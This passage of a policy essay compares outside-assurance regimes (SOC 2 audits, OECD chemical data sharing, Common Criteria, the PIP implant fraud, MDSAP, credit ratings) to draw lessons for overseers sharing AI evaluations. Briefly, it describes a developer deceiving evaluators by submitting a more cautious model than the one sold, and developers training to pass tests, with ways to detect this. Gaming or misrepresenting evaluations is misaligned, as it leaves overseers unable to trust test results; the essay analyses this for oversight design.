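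Professional status is only a partial answer. American accounting firms that do this work generally have to enrol in peer review, and customers may take enrolment as a sign of quality. But Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, nobody may have inspected its work. (Pearlman works for a company that sells an alternative way of checking suppliers.)

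### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 these worries came to focus on Delve, an American start-up that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and meeting privacy rules. Inc. says it was valued at $300 million. The anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used firms that approved the results without real checks. The Tech (2026), MIT's newspaper, describes the writer as a former Delve client. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, one accusation was that draft reports contained conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

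Delve denies the allegations, and by mid-June 2026 they remained unproven, Corporate Compliance Insights reported. The company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Several of its clients announced that they were moving to competitors. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, ended its relationship with the company, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Clients and investors may leave a company simply to protect their own reputations, so neither event is evidence that the allegations are true. Pearlman reports that the AICPA issued a notice about allegations against a compliance vendor he does not name. The AICPA promised action against any members found to have done substandard work, lacked a licence or not taken part in peer review.

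Someone with enough of the reports could test Delve's explanation. Templates would explain shared headings and similar descriptions of common controls, such as passwords. They would be a much weaker explanation if a health-data company and a games company had the same risk assessment, sample sizes and results. A customer with one report cannot make this comparison, and pooling reports is harder because SOC 2 reports are restricted to specified readers. The restriction is reasonable because outsiders could misread a report about a system they do not understand. AI evaluations will often be confidential too, so overseers who receive them from the same evaluator would need permission to show them to one another.

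## Chemical and software-security tests accepted across borders

A customer can hardly tell from a single SOC 2 report whether the auditor ran the tests. American drug and pesticide regulators had a similar problem in the 1970s with the animal studies that companies sent them. After a large fraud at one laboratory, they wrote rules on how laboratories must work and what records they must keep. Similar rules now support an international system in which 45 countries accept each other's data on the safety of chemicals. Under a comparable arrangement, governments accept each other's certificates for security products such as firewalls and smart cards, though they have accepted less since 2014.

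### The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

Before approving a pesticide, a regulator wants to know how it affects animals that eat it for months or years. Manufacturers often pay an outside laboratory to test this, then send its report to the regulator. In the 1970s, the largest private laboratory in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago. According to *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* (2023), IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all the tests done by private laboratories in the country.

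Mistakes and inconsistencies in IBT's data eventually brought an expert from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the laboratory. The expert found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete safety data and invented records, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history from RQA, an association of people who check research quality. Regulators had been reading IBT's reports for years, but they could not tell from a table of body weights whether anyone had weighed the rats.

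The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them then needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of giving the government false information. *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* describes the people convicted as employees of IBT and of Monsanto, a chemical company that had paid for long-term toxicity tests at IBT.

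Some arithmetic shows how hard IBT was to avoid. Suppose an application for a new pesticide included five studies from private laboratories, each with a 35% chance of coming from IBT. The chance that at least one did is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88.

In practice a manufacturer probably sent several studies to the same laboratory, so IBT's work would have covered fewer products but made up more of the evidence on each. Either way, agencies were relying on the same evaluator without ever having agreed to. This could easily happen with AI, since so few organisations can test the most capable models.

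According to RQA, the FDA found similar problems at other laboratories, and its Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect in June 1979. The EPA proposed its own rules after learning of the allegations against IBT.

### How a study becomes acceptable abroad

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981. The decision obliges each member country to accept another's safety data for assessment if the laboratory used the OECD's test guidelines and followed its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. It covers health and environmental studies but not trials on patients. Non-member countries have been able to join since 1997, and the OECD lists seven that take part fully alongside its 38 members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

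A test guideline describes how to run a test. For a 90-day feeding study, for example, it sets the number of animals at each dose and the organs the laboratory must examine. The OECD wants enough detail for laboratories anywhere to test a chemical the same way, so that a regulator in Seoul knows what a laboratory in Madrid did without having to ask.

Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory is run. OECD (2015) calls it a "managerial quality control system" for planning, performing, monitoring, recording and reporting studies. Each study has one named scientist responsible for it, and quality-assurance staff who take no part in the study check it. The laboratory must also archive its raw data. The American version, EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), has separate sections on storing and retrieving records and on how long to keep them.

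The archive lets an outsider reconstruct the study. Suppose a report states that rat 17 had a healthy liver after two years. An inspector can look up the day the rat arrived, its weekly weights, the doses it received and the initials of whoever gave them, and can examine the slide of its liver under a microscope. If the archive records the rat's death in week 30 and also its weight in week 40, at least one of those records is wrong. This check is not re-performance, because the inspector doesn't repeat the experiment, but it would have caught much of what the FDA's visitor saw at IBT.

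National inspectorates look in the archives, and under a European Union directive each member state must check any laboratory on its territory that claims to follow the practice rules. A Brazilian regulator that accepts a German study is relying on German inspectors it has probably never met, so the inspectorates also visit each other, much as regulators supervise the auditors in the single-audit programme for medical devices. A regulator that doubts a particular study can request an inspection or a study audit in another country without waiting for the next routine inspection. OECD (2022) lists guidance from 2000 on making these requests.

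According to the OECD, each national programme has an evaluation visit every ten years. An inspectorate can change a lot between visits. The OECD counted seven visits in 2022, including ones to Korea, India and the EPA, after postponing all the visits for 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

In the United States, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA inspected few of the laboratories that test pesticides in fiscal years 2009 to 2013 and had trouble choosing which ones to visit. The GAO also recommended that the EPA and the FDA find a way to tell each other about planned and completed inspections. The two agencies apparently had no settled way of doing this, though dozens of governments were relying on their inspections. These findings don't show that the data were bad, but inspection is the part of the system that a foreign regulator can least easily see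 and that an agency short of money can most easily cut.

### Accepting the data without accepting the decision

A member that accepts a study can still draw its own conclusions about the chemical and choose which tests to require. Norecopa, a Norwegian centre for alternatives to animal testing, warns in *OECD Guidelines for the testing of chemicals and related documents* that the guidelines should not be confused with data requirements, which are up to national authorities. The European Union's directive on laboratory inspection does not cover the interpretation and evaluation of results.

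Suppose a 90-day study of a new weedkiller finds no harm in rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and liver damage at 50. Three countries accept the study. The first divides the harmless dose by 100, a common allowance for differences between rats and people and among people, to get a safe intake of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. It approves the weedkiller because people would take in much less than that from residues on its crops. The second calculates the same limit but refuses approval because many of its farmers drink from shallow wells near the fields. The third wants a study on bees before it decides. The three countries respond differently, but none has to repeat the rat study.

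An AI version of this arrangement would require overseers to accept that Claude Mythos Preview took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. A bank supervisor and a hospital regulator could still disagree completely about what to do next. The UK's financial authorities were already close to this arrangement in April 2026, but no rule required anyone to accept the figure, and no inspectorate had checked how the institute kept its records.

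Data and judgment cannot always be separated cleanly. "Liver damage at 50 milligrams" is a pathologist's reading of a slide, and another pathologist might read it differently. The OECD's guidance therefore includes a 2014 document on peer review of histopathology, in which a second specialist reviews the first one's readings of tissue. Grades on a model's answers about pathogens mix data and judgment in the same way, so an overseer that accepts them as data also accepts some of the graders' judgment.

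### What the savings figure measures

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net savings from its chemical safety work at about €309.5 million a year, using data from 2016 to 2018. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* still gives this figure. Most of it comes from pesticides, and the calculation is short. Companies introduced an average of 11 new pesticides a year, with testing costs of €21.5 million each, or €236.5 million in total. They sold each one in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumes that without the system, every region after the first would have refused 35% of the data and made the company repeat those tests:

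2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million.

The estimated savings depend on the assumed 35% refusal rate. For pesticides, the saving would be €59 million at a rate of 10% and €414 million at 70%. The OECD took the 35% from a survey of companies, which benefit from the system, but it argues that the figure is conservative because countries would be unlikely to accept so much data produced by methods other than their own. Even the lower amount is several times what governments and the OECD spend on the whole programme, about €8.4 million a year. The OECD also estimates that the programme spares 32,702 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

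The estimate leaves out mistakes that a repeated test would have exposed. In the weedkiller example, three rat studies would have cost more and killed more rats, but they might also have revealed a mistake by the first laboratory. Nobody seems to know how often that would happen. An estimate of the savings from shared AI evaluations would also leave out such mistakes unless some overseers kept repeating tests and counted the disagreements.

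### Certificates for security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects, against what threats, and how. A licensed laboratory then checks the design documents, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. A certification body, often a government agency, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 2000, other members accept that certificate without a new evaluation.

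The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, calls the lowest "functionally tested" and the next "structurally tested". At the highest level, the developer has to verify the design mathematically. A higher level does not mean the product protects against more, because a manufacturer could write a narrow security target that leaves out remote attacks and get a high level for what remained.

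A country that wants to issue certificates must first show that it can apply the standard properly, and experts from other members then periodically assess its certification body. These assessments resemble the OECD's visits, but recognising a certificate requires more trust. A chemical regulator draws its own conclusion from a study, whereas a government that recognises a security certificate accepts the laboratory's conclusion that the product meets its target.

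Even so, this isn't a decision to use the product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* recommends certified products but says a certificate is not an endorsement or a warranty.

### Why governments accepted less after 2014

Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. At that level, evaluators study the design and some of the source code and then try to break in, and how far they get depends on their skill and the time they have. Two laboratories could put quite different amounts of effort into their level 4 reports, and a foreign government could not easily tell the difference. The members wanted comparable results that another laboratory could reproduce at a reasonable cost.

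Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) replaced their earlier agreement in September 2014. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains the new limits in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Members recognise certificates up to level 2, optionally with requirements on how the manufacturer fixes flaws. They also recognise certificates that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, which sets out the security requirements for one kind of product, such as network devices or disk encryption. An accompanying document prescribes how laboratories must test those requirements. Experts from governments, laboratories and manufacturers write the two documents together.

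A certificate at level 3 or higher that doesn't follow such a profile counts as level 2 abroad, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. Foreign governments therefore don't have to give a laboratory any credit for spending an extra six months examining a firewall's source code. A government that can't tell excellent work from poor work has good reason to credit neither, though this seems wasteful because some of those laboratories surely did excellent work.

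Membership has grown since then, but only among countries that do not issue certificates. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) shows 30 members in January 2019, 18 of which issued certificates. By May 2026, 18 members issued certificates and 18 only accepted them, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026).

In 2019 Britain stopped issuing certificates, though it still recognises those of other members. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that British developers and buyers showed little demand for it. The decision makes sense for Britain, but if enough capable members did the same, the rest would be accepting certificates from a shrinking group of issuers, with fewer experts left to check them.

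### How Europe went further

European governments have long accepted higher-level certificates from each other. Under an older agreement, SOG-IS (2010), they generally recognised certificates up to level 4. Viou (2026) explains in a paper for the French forum CyberCercle that they recognised higher levels only in a few technical domains, such as smart cards and hardware with security boxes.

Governments accept one another's security tests of smart cards, even though the tests are difficult. Attacking a card may mean measuring its power use or firing a laser at the chip, and few people do either well. European laboratories can share results partly because they have agreed on how to score an attack. They add up points for the time it took, the attacker's expertise and inside knowledge, and the equipment. A card passes if every attack that works scores above a set threshold. Evaluators still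 need skill to find the attacks, but a laboratory in France and another in Germany can compare what they found. Testers of AI safeguards could score attacks in much the same way, for instance by the expert hours it took to get a dangerous answer from a model.

The European Union has since replaced the national schemes with a single one, the EUCC, which has issued certificates since February 2025. Atsec, a company that certifies products, reports in *One year of EUCC* that the national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. EUCC certificates have two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how hard the laboratory looked for weaknesses. For the high level, a national authority must authorise both the laboratory and the certification body, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The laboratory must also show that it can test a product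 against state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

Full mutual recognition between the European and worldwide systems has not yet been agreed. ENISA states that members outside Europe will recognise an EUCC certificate as before if it comes from a public certification body that already issues certificates under the worldwide arrangement. If it comes from a private body, the national authority must also oversee that certificate. The method is the same in both cases, so the extra condition depends only on who issues the certificate.

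sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of certificates, shows what this means in practice. It lists French software for electronic identity documents with EUCC certificates from May and June 2026 at levels 4+ and 5+. Outside Europe, a government need treat them only as level 2 unless they follow a collaborative profile.

### When everyone uses the same method

Governments accept the most from each other when they have agreed on the method and left little to the evaluator's judgment. The 2014 change to the Common Criteria fits this pattern well, and so does the chemical system, in a different way. Its members accept both skin tests and far harder two-year cancer studies because each member makes the hardest judgments itself. The smart-card laboratories show that governments can also accept skilled work across borders if a small group shares a scoring method and monitors its members.

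Agreement on a test method can lead every laboratory to overlook the same hazard. Academic researchers have made this complaint about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and food-can linings. Regulators gave great weight to a few large industry-funded studies that followed the guidelines, and much less to many university studies that used other methods and reported effects at low doses. Defenders of the regulators reply that the large studies used more animals and kept fuller records. Both sides can be right, because good records show that a laboratory did what it reported, but not that it measured the right effect. A study using a new method may detect a real hazard even if its records are too poor for anyone to reconstruct the work.

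The OECD's rules leave some room for new methods. The OECD says it continuously expands and updates the guidelines, with help from regulators, industry, universities, and environmental and animal-welfare groups. A regulator that has to accept a guideline study can still read other studies or require more tests, but the rules cannot make a busy regulator do so.

Security profiles can take years to revise. According to Common Criteria announcements, version 2.0 of the disk-encryption profiles received corrections in February 2019, but a draft of version 3.0 went out for comment only in November 2025. The network-device profile moved faster, from version 2.0 in May 2017 to a corrected version 3.0 by December 2023. Guidance on evaluating products in the cloud first appeared in February 2024, well over a decade after businesses began renting cloud computers.

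The product changes too. Zorz (2026) points out in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate applies to a particular version and configuration, and does not show that the product is secure today. Since June 2019, members of the worldwide arrangement have moved certificates to an archive after five years unless someone extends them. Five years may be reasonable for a smart card, but it would be far too long for an AI model, given that the AI Security Institute's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date within about a month.

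AI overseers can probably agree more easily on records than on tests. If a committee took even two years to approve a cyber test, the models it was meant for would be out of use, and developers would have had time to train for it. A rule on record-keeping would last longer. It would require evaluators to keep every answer the model gave, the exact version, the software around it, the computing budget, and the failed runs as well as the successful ones. Overseers could agree on such a rule while still arguing about which tests matter. They would also need to send someone to inspect the archive from time to time, without letting the evaluator choose which runs to show.

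## Medical devices: a failed certificate and a shared audit

An inspector can use good records to catch a fraud only by comparing the right ones. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, issued the certificate that let Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, sell its implants throughout the European Union. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. For the last seven of those years, PIP was filling implants with a silicone gel it had no permission to use.

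### One certificate for the whole of Europe

In the European Union, no government agency approves most medical devices before they go on sale. The maker of a riskier device instead hires a notified body. This is usually a private company that a member state has judged fit to assess devices and has reported to the European Commission. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state, and no other country repeats the assessment. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. (Europe's AI rules use notified bodies too.)

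TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. After Europe moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also needed approval for its implant design. It submitted the design on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company carried out the audits or took part in them.

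The auditors saw the design file, manufacturing instructions and batch records, but did not test any implants. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) explains that the company certified PIP's quality management system, as European law required for this type of device. In the terms used for AI, this was a compliance audit, not a product test. A surgeon who saw the CE mark on the box could easily have thought that the implants themselves had been tested.

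The French medical-devices agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. It found that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil, the brand named in the approved file. PIP was in liquidation before the end of the month. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the substitute gel caused inflammation. Criminal investigators later found that PIP had first used this gel in October 2002. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison.

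Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries had received PIP implants, about 47,000 of them in Britain, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) puts the total at 300,000.

American authorities refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants in May 2000, but nobody sent the decision to TÜV Rheinland. The refusal came two years before the fraud began, so it can't have been about the gel used in the fraud. Still, a certifier that knew of the refusal would have had a reason to check PIP more closely.

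### What the auditors could have found

PIP's design file, instructions and batch records all listed Nusil gel as the filling for every implant. The company deleted records of the other gel from its purchasing database, and staff hid the gel whenever they heard that an audit was coming. Spending more time on the batch records would not have shown an auditor that PIP was using another gel.

But PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil gel purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none. It made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the three previous years together. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited from 24 to 26 November 2004, when the year's purchasing records were nearly complete.

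TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials, including other products from Nusil, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to identify the right gel and the right implants, then allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. This argument is fair for a small shortfall but much less convincing for a year with no purchases. Stocks could explain that year only if PIP had started it with enough gel for three normal years, even though it had been buying less since 2002.

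The Cour de cassation accepted the lower court's view that two other checks would have worked. One was an unannounced visit, because PIP hid the gel only when it had warning. The other was a single letter asking the supplier how much it had delivered. The letter would have to go directly to the supplier, because a confirmation can be forged, as happened with the bank confirmation that Parmalat's auditors relied on. A laboratory could also have analysed the gel from an implant bought on the open market.

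An AI developer could deceive an evaluator in much the same way, by supplying a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. All the documents about the tested version would be accurate. An overseer could open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and repeat some of the test questions. It could also compare the number of test runs the developer reports with the computing time they would have needed, as an auditor could have compared the number of implants with the amount of gel.

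### Whether the certifier had to look

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German patient who wanted €40,000 in damages. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there were signs that a device might break the rules, the bodies had to take every step needed to fulfil their duties. The court left national courts to decide whether there had been any such signs, and they reached opposite conclusions.

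German courts found that TÜV Rheinland had done its job and could not have detected the fraud. The company counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, the last of them final in 2023, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims against it. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that French criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud.

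In French civil proceedings, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the certifier should have investigated further because it had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records. In 2021, appeal courts in Paris and Aix-en-Provence both found against the company. The Paris court held it liable only for a limited period (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The Aix-en-Provence court thought that the duty of vigilance was stronger for products already suspected of being risky (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

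In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It treated the missing gel purchases as the warning sign. TÜV Rheinland had disputed other supposed signs, arguing for example that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009, but the court did not need to settle those points. However, it quashed the award because the lower court had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants going back to April 2001, before the fraud began, and sent the case to an appeal court in Lyon.

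The French decision seems right on the facts, since the auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing records. But under the European ruling, a certifier that never opened those records might have had no sign of a problem to act on, and so perhaps no liability, which gives auditors a reason to check less.

In January 2024 a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). That is an average of at least €16,500 each, close to the €16,555 average for 13 women in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that rate, paying 400,000 women would cost €6.6 billion, so suing the certifier is a doubtful substitute for catching the fraud. *Product Liability and Safety 2026*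 (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) cites two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, which again hold that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect.

### What Europe changed, and may change back

According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's new device rules. Under the 2017 regulation, a notified body must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of riskier devices at least once every five years. During the visit, it must test a sample of the devices, or of material from the production line, against the approved design. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body's regular audits must include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the number of finished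 devices. PIP would probably have failed that check in 2004. The fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so at least one unannounced visit would have happened during it, though perhaps only after several years.

The regulation also changed how governments supervise notified bodies. A member state used to decide alone whether a company on its territory was good enough to be a notified body, and every other member state had to accept its decision. Now experts from the Commission and other member states join the assessment. This makes sense because patients in all these countries depend on it.

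Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected these stronger powers to take several years to have an effect. It also complained that a notified body had refused to release data about a device, citing its contract with the manufacturer and its duty of secrecy. An outsider who wants to check a notified body's work may therefore be able to see only the certificate.

The Commission now proposes to relax some of the rules. In an open letter publicised in July 2026 by TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' association, notified bodies warned that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced production checks. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* quotes the association's director, Joachim Bühler, who expects inspectors to discover many defects only after someone becomes suspicious or patients are harmed. That would be close to the standard in the 2017 court ruling. The association has an interest in the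 matter, and its statement also warns that the reform endangers notified bodies' finances. After the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December, TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) also uses private auditors, but regulators see much more of their work. Its full members are the device regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The European Union, Britain, Singapore and the World Health Organization are observers. The full members began planning the program in 2012 and ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

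All the auditors follow the same public manual. It divides a manufacturer's work into processes, such as purchasing, design and production, and gives the auditor a set of tasks for each. Most tasks come from ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. Others check a requirement that only one country has. A manufacturer must include in the audit every member country where it sells its devices, according to Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026). It therefore can't leave out a country whose rules it expects to fail.

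Suppose a company sells insulin pumps in Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditor examines its complaints system once, reading a sample of complaints and interviewing the people who handle them. The auditor then checks whether the company reported serious injuries to each government within that government's deadline. Worldwide, such deadlines range from immediately to 30 days. If the company reports every injury on day 20, it may meet one regulator's deadline but miss another's, and both regulators can learn this from the same files.

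The auditor grades each failure from 1 to 5, so that regulators in different countries judge its seriousness in much the same way. The method is from a 2012 document by the Global Harmonization Task Force, the predecessor of IMDRF. A first failure starts at 1 if it is in an area that affects the device only indirectly, such as document control, and at 3 if it is in an area that affects the device directly, such as production. The grade rises by one if the auditors found the same failure in either of the last two audits, by one if the company has no written procedure, and by one if faulty devices left the factory, up to the maximum of 5. For example, a first production failure that let faulty pumps leave the factory would get a 4.

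This leaves the auditor some judgment, mainly about what counts as a failure, but very little about how to score it. AI evaluators could grade weaknesses in a developer's safeguards by a similar rule, but they would first have to agree on which safeguards affect the danger directly.

### Who checks the auditors

Fifteen auditing organisations could carry out these audits by mid-2025. The five regulators assess them jointly, using an international standard for certification bodies and extra criteria from IMDRF. *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026), a talk by a scientist at Japan's device regulator, presents this as work-sharing that saves regulators' resources. According to a Brazilian official at the same workshop, the regulators read an organisation's procedures, visit its offices and watch it carry out three audits before recognising it. They then assess it regularly and watch further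 audits. TÜV Rheinland's Korean branch is one of the organisations doing this work.

Watching an audit shows regulators things that paperwork can't, such as whether the auditor asks to see the storeroom. But they can watch only a few of the audits, because the organisations conducted 31,426 between January 2018 and May 2025, or about 4,200 a year. If the regulators watched one a year from each of the 15 organisations, they would see about one audit in 280. The true share may be higher because they also watch audits run from an organisation's important branch offices. Auditors also know when regulators are watching and could behave differently, as PIP's staff did when they hid the gel.

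### What each regulator does with the report

Canada goes furthest, requiring an MDSAP certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices. Brazil uses MDSAP reports to issue the manufacturing certificates it requires for devices in its two highest risk classes. Japan may inspect a company remotely instead of visiting, and Australia uses the programme to avoid duplicate audits, according to *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*.

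The American FDA accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections. Mafnas's *FDA's Utilization of MDSAP Audits* lists the inspections the agency still carries out itself. These include inspections prompted by a specific concern, follow-up visits after it has found violations, inspections connected with the approval of a particular device, and checks on radiation rules. Each regulator reviews the report independently, and the FDA ignores failures that break only other countries' rules. In this respect the programme resembles the mutual acceptance of chemical data.

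The FDA uses the reports to enforce its rules as well as to cancel visits. If it has sent a company a warning letter for having no complaints procedure, a later MDSAP report can show that the company now has one, and the agency can close the case. A bad report can lead to a meeting, a directed inspection or a block on imports. If a whistleblower accuses a company of misconduct, the FDA can ask the auditing organisation to look into specific points. That is convenient, but for a serious accusation the FDA would do better to send its own inspectors, because the accused company pays the auditing organisation, which may also have missed the problem at its last visit.

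South Korea isn't a full member, but its regulator relies on the reports without accepting them all. It normally reviews documents instead of visiting the site, and assesses national requirements separately. If the MDSAP auditor found one grade 5 failure, or two or more grade 4 failures, Korean inspectors still visit the site. In 2025 companies submitted 54 MDSAP reports or certificates to the Korean regulator, and 40 of these replaced a first visit.

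Even this limited sharing was difficult in practice, because Korean and MDSAP certificates expired at different times and companies struggled to combine the two audits. The reporting deadlines also differed, at 7 days for Korean reports and 45 for MDSAP reports. Korea has now aligned the deadlines, although auditors must still tell companies about failures within 7 days. AI overseers that want to share evaluations should expect similar timing problems, which matter because a report that arrives after the release decision can't inform it.

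### How many use it, and whether it works

At least 7,357 sites took part by mid-2025, up from 229 when the programme started its quarterly count. Much of the early growth came around the time Canada was replacing its own scheme with MDSAP, which companies had to join to keep selling there. In the year to June 2025, the number of sites grew only 4.2%, according to Levy and colleagues. High participation therefore does not show that manufacturers find the audits good or cheap.

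The programme does send auditors to places the FDA seldom reaches. About 65% of MDSAP audits in the 2025 fiscal year took place outside the United States, compared with 21% of the FDA's own inspections. Participants supplied 59% of the highest-risk device lines that America imported in 2025. Without a shared audit, many foreign factories might wait a long time for an inspector.

The evidence on costs is thin. In a 2024 Japanese survey, 67.5% of organisations reported a cost benefit and 85% were able to reduce on-site audits. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 40, and companies that had chosen to join were likely to be satisfied. The survey did not measure whether the audits found what they should.

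The programme's governing council judged the pilot a success, but the council consists of the regulators who created the programme. The FDA could test the programme more convincingly by inspecting a hundred randomly chosen sites soon after their MDSAP audits and counting the serious problems that only one of the two teams found. It would then have to make a hundred of the routine visits it hoped to avoid. The regulators have apparently not published any such comparison, so the claim that the shared audit is as good as the inspection it replaces rests mainly on how carefully they choose and monitor the auditors.

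### Would it have caught PIP?

A shared audit of PIP would have had some advantages. Five regulators would have received the full report, and any of them might have asked why it had no figures on gel. The regulators would also have watched some of the auditors' work elsewhere. The auditors would have had to warn them of the most serious findings within five days, and Brazil can respond to such a warning by suspending a product or sending its own inspectors.

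But the auditors would still have been examining a quality system, on visits that the company normally knows about in advance, so PIP could have hidden the gel from them too. Catching the fraud would have depended on somebody comparing purchases with production, which the European regulation now explicitly requires. The regulators could still have inspected for cause, but if TÜV Rheinland is right that PIP's rupture rate looked ordinary until late 2009, they might have had no cause for seven years. Because a successful fraud produces no complaints, regulators that give up routine visits should keep making a few at random.

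Both systems also let the manufacturer choose and pay its auditor. An auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client to one of the other 14 organisations, and the regulators who depend on its report will not necessarily find out why the client left. Joint supervision reduces this risk because an organisation that loses its recognition loses all its MDSAP clients at once. That threat deters obvious negligence much more than it deters an auditor from leaving one more file unopened. The regulators could instead assign the auditor and collect the fee themselves, so that the industry would still pay but manufacturers could not choose their auditors. Neither Europe's reforms nor MDSAP made that change.

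## Credit ratings written into several regulators' rules

A credit rating is a firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. A company that borrows by selling bonds chooses and pays the firm that rates it. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of the world's ratings. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, AAA is the safest grade, and BBB− or higher counts as investment grade.

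Over several decades, the regulators of banks, securities firms, insurers and money-market funds wrote credit ratings into their rules. One agency's rating could determine whether thousands of institutions could buy a bond and how much capital they had to hold against it. (Capital is money from a firm's owners, which absorbs losses before customers lose anything.) Before 2008 the agencies badly misjudged securities made from American mortgages, and the regulators had little analysis of their own to check the ratings against.

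### How one opinion came to serve so many regulators

In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the rating agencies' manuals to identify such bonds. State insurance regulators also came to use ratings when setting insurers' capital. In 1975 the SEC did the same for securities firms. To keep firms from using flattering ratings from unknown agencies, it counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, starting with the three that already dominated the business. In 1991 it used ratings to limit the investments of money-market funds, which hold savings that people may withdraw at any time. The Basel II standards of 2004 then brought ratings into bank capital rules in many other countries.

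None of these regulators had the staff to study thousands of bonds, and investors had used the agencies for decades, so relying on their ratings was reasonable. But the SEC's list made it hard for new agencies to find customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that nobody could tell any longer whether the listed agencies were passing a market test, because regulated firms had to heed their ratings even if they thought them inaccurate.

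### How a pool of risky loans became AAA

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains the new securities with an example of two bonds. Each bond pays $1 unless it defaults, which has a 10% chance of happening and leaves it paying nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones.

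If the defaults are related, the chance becomes

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9,

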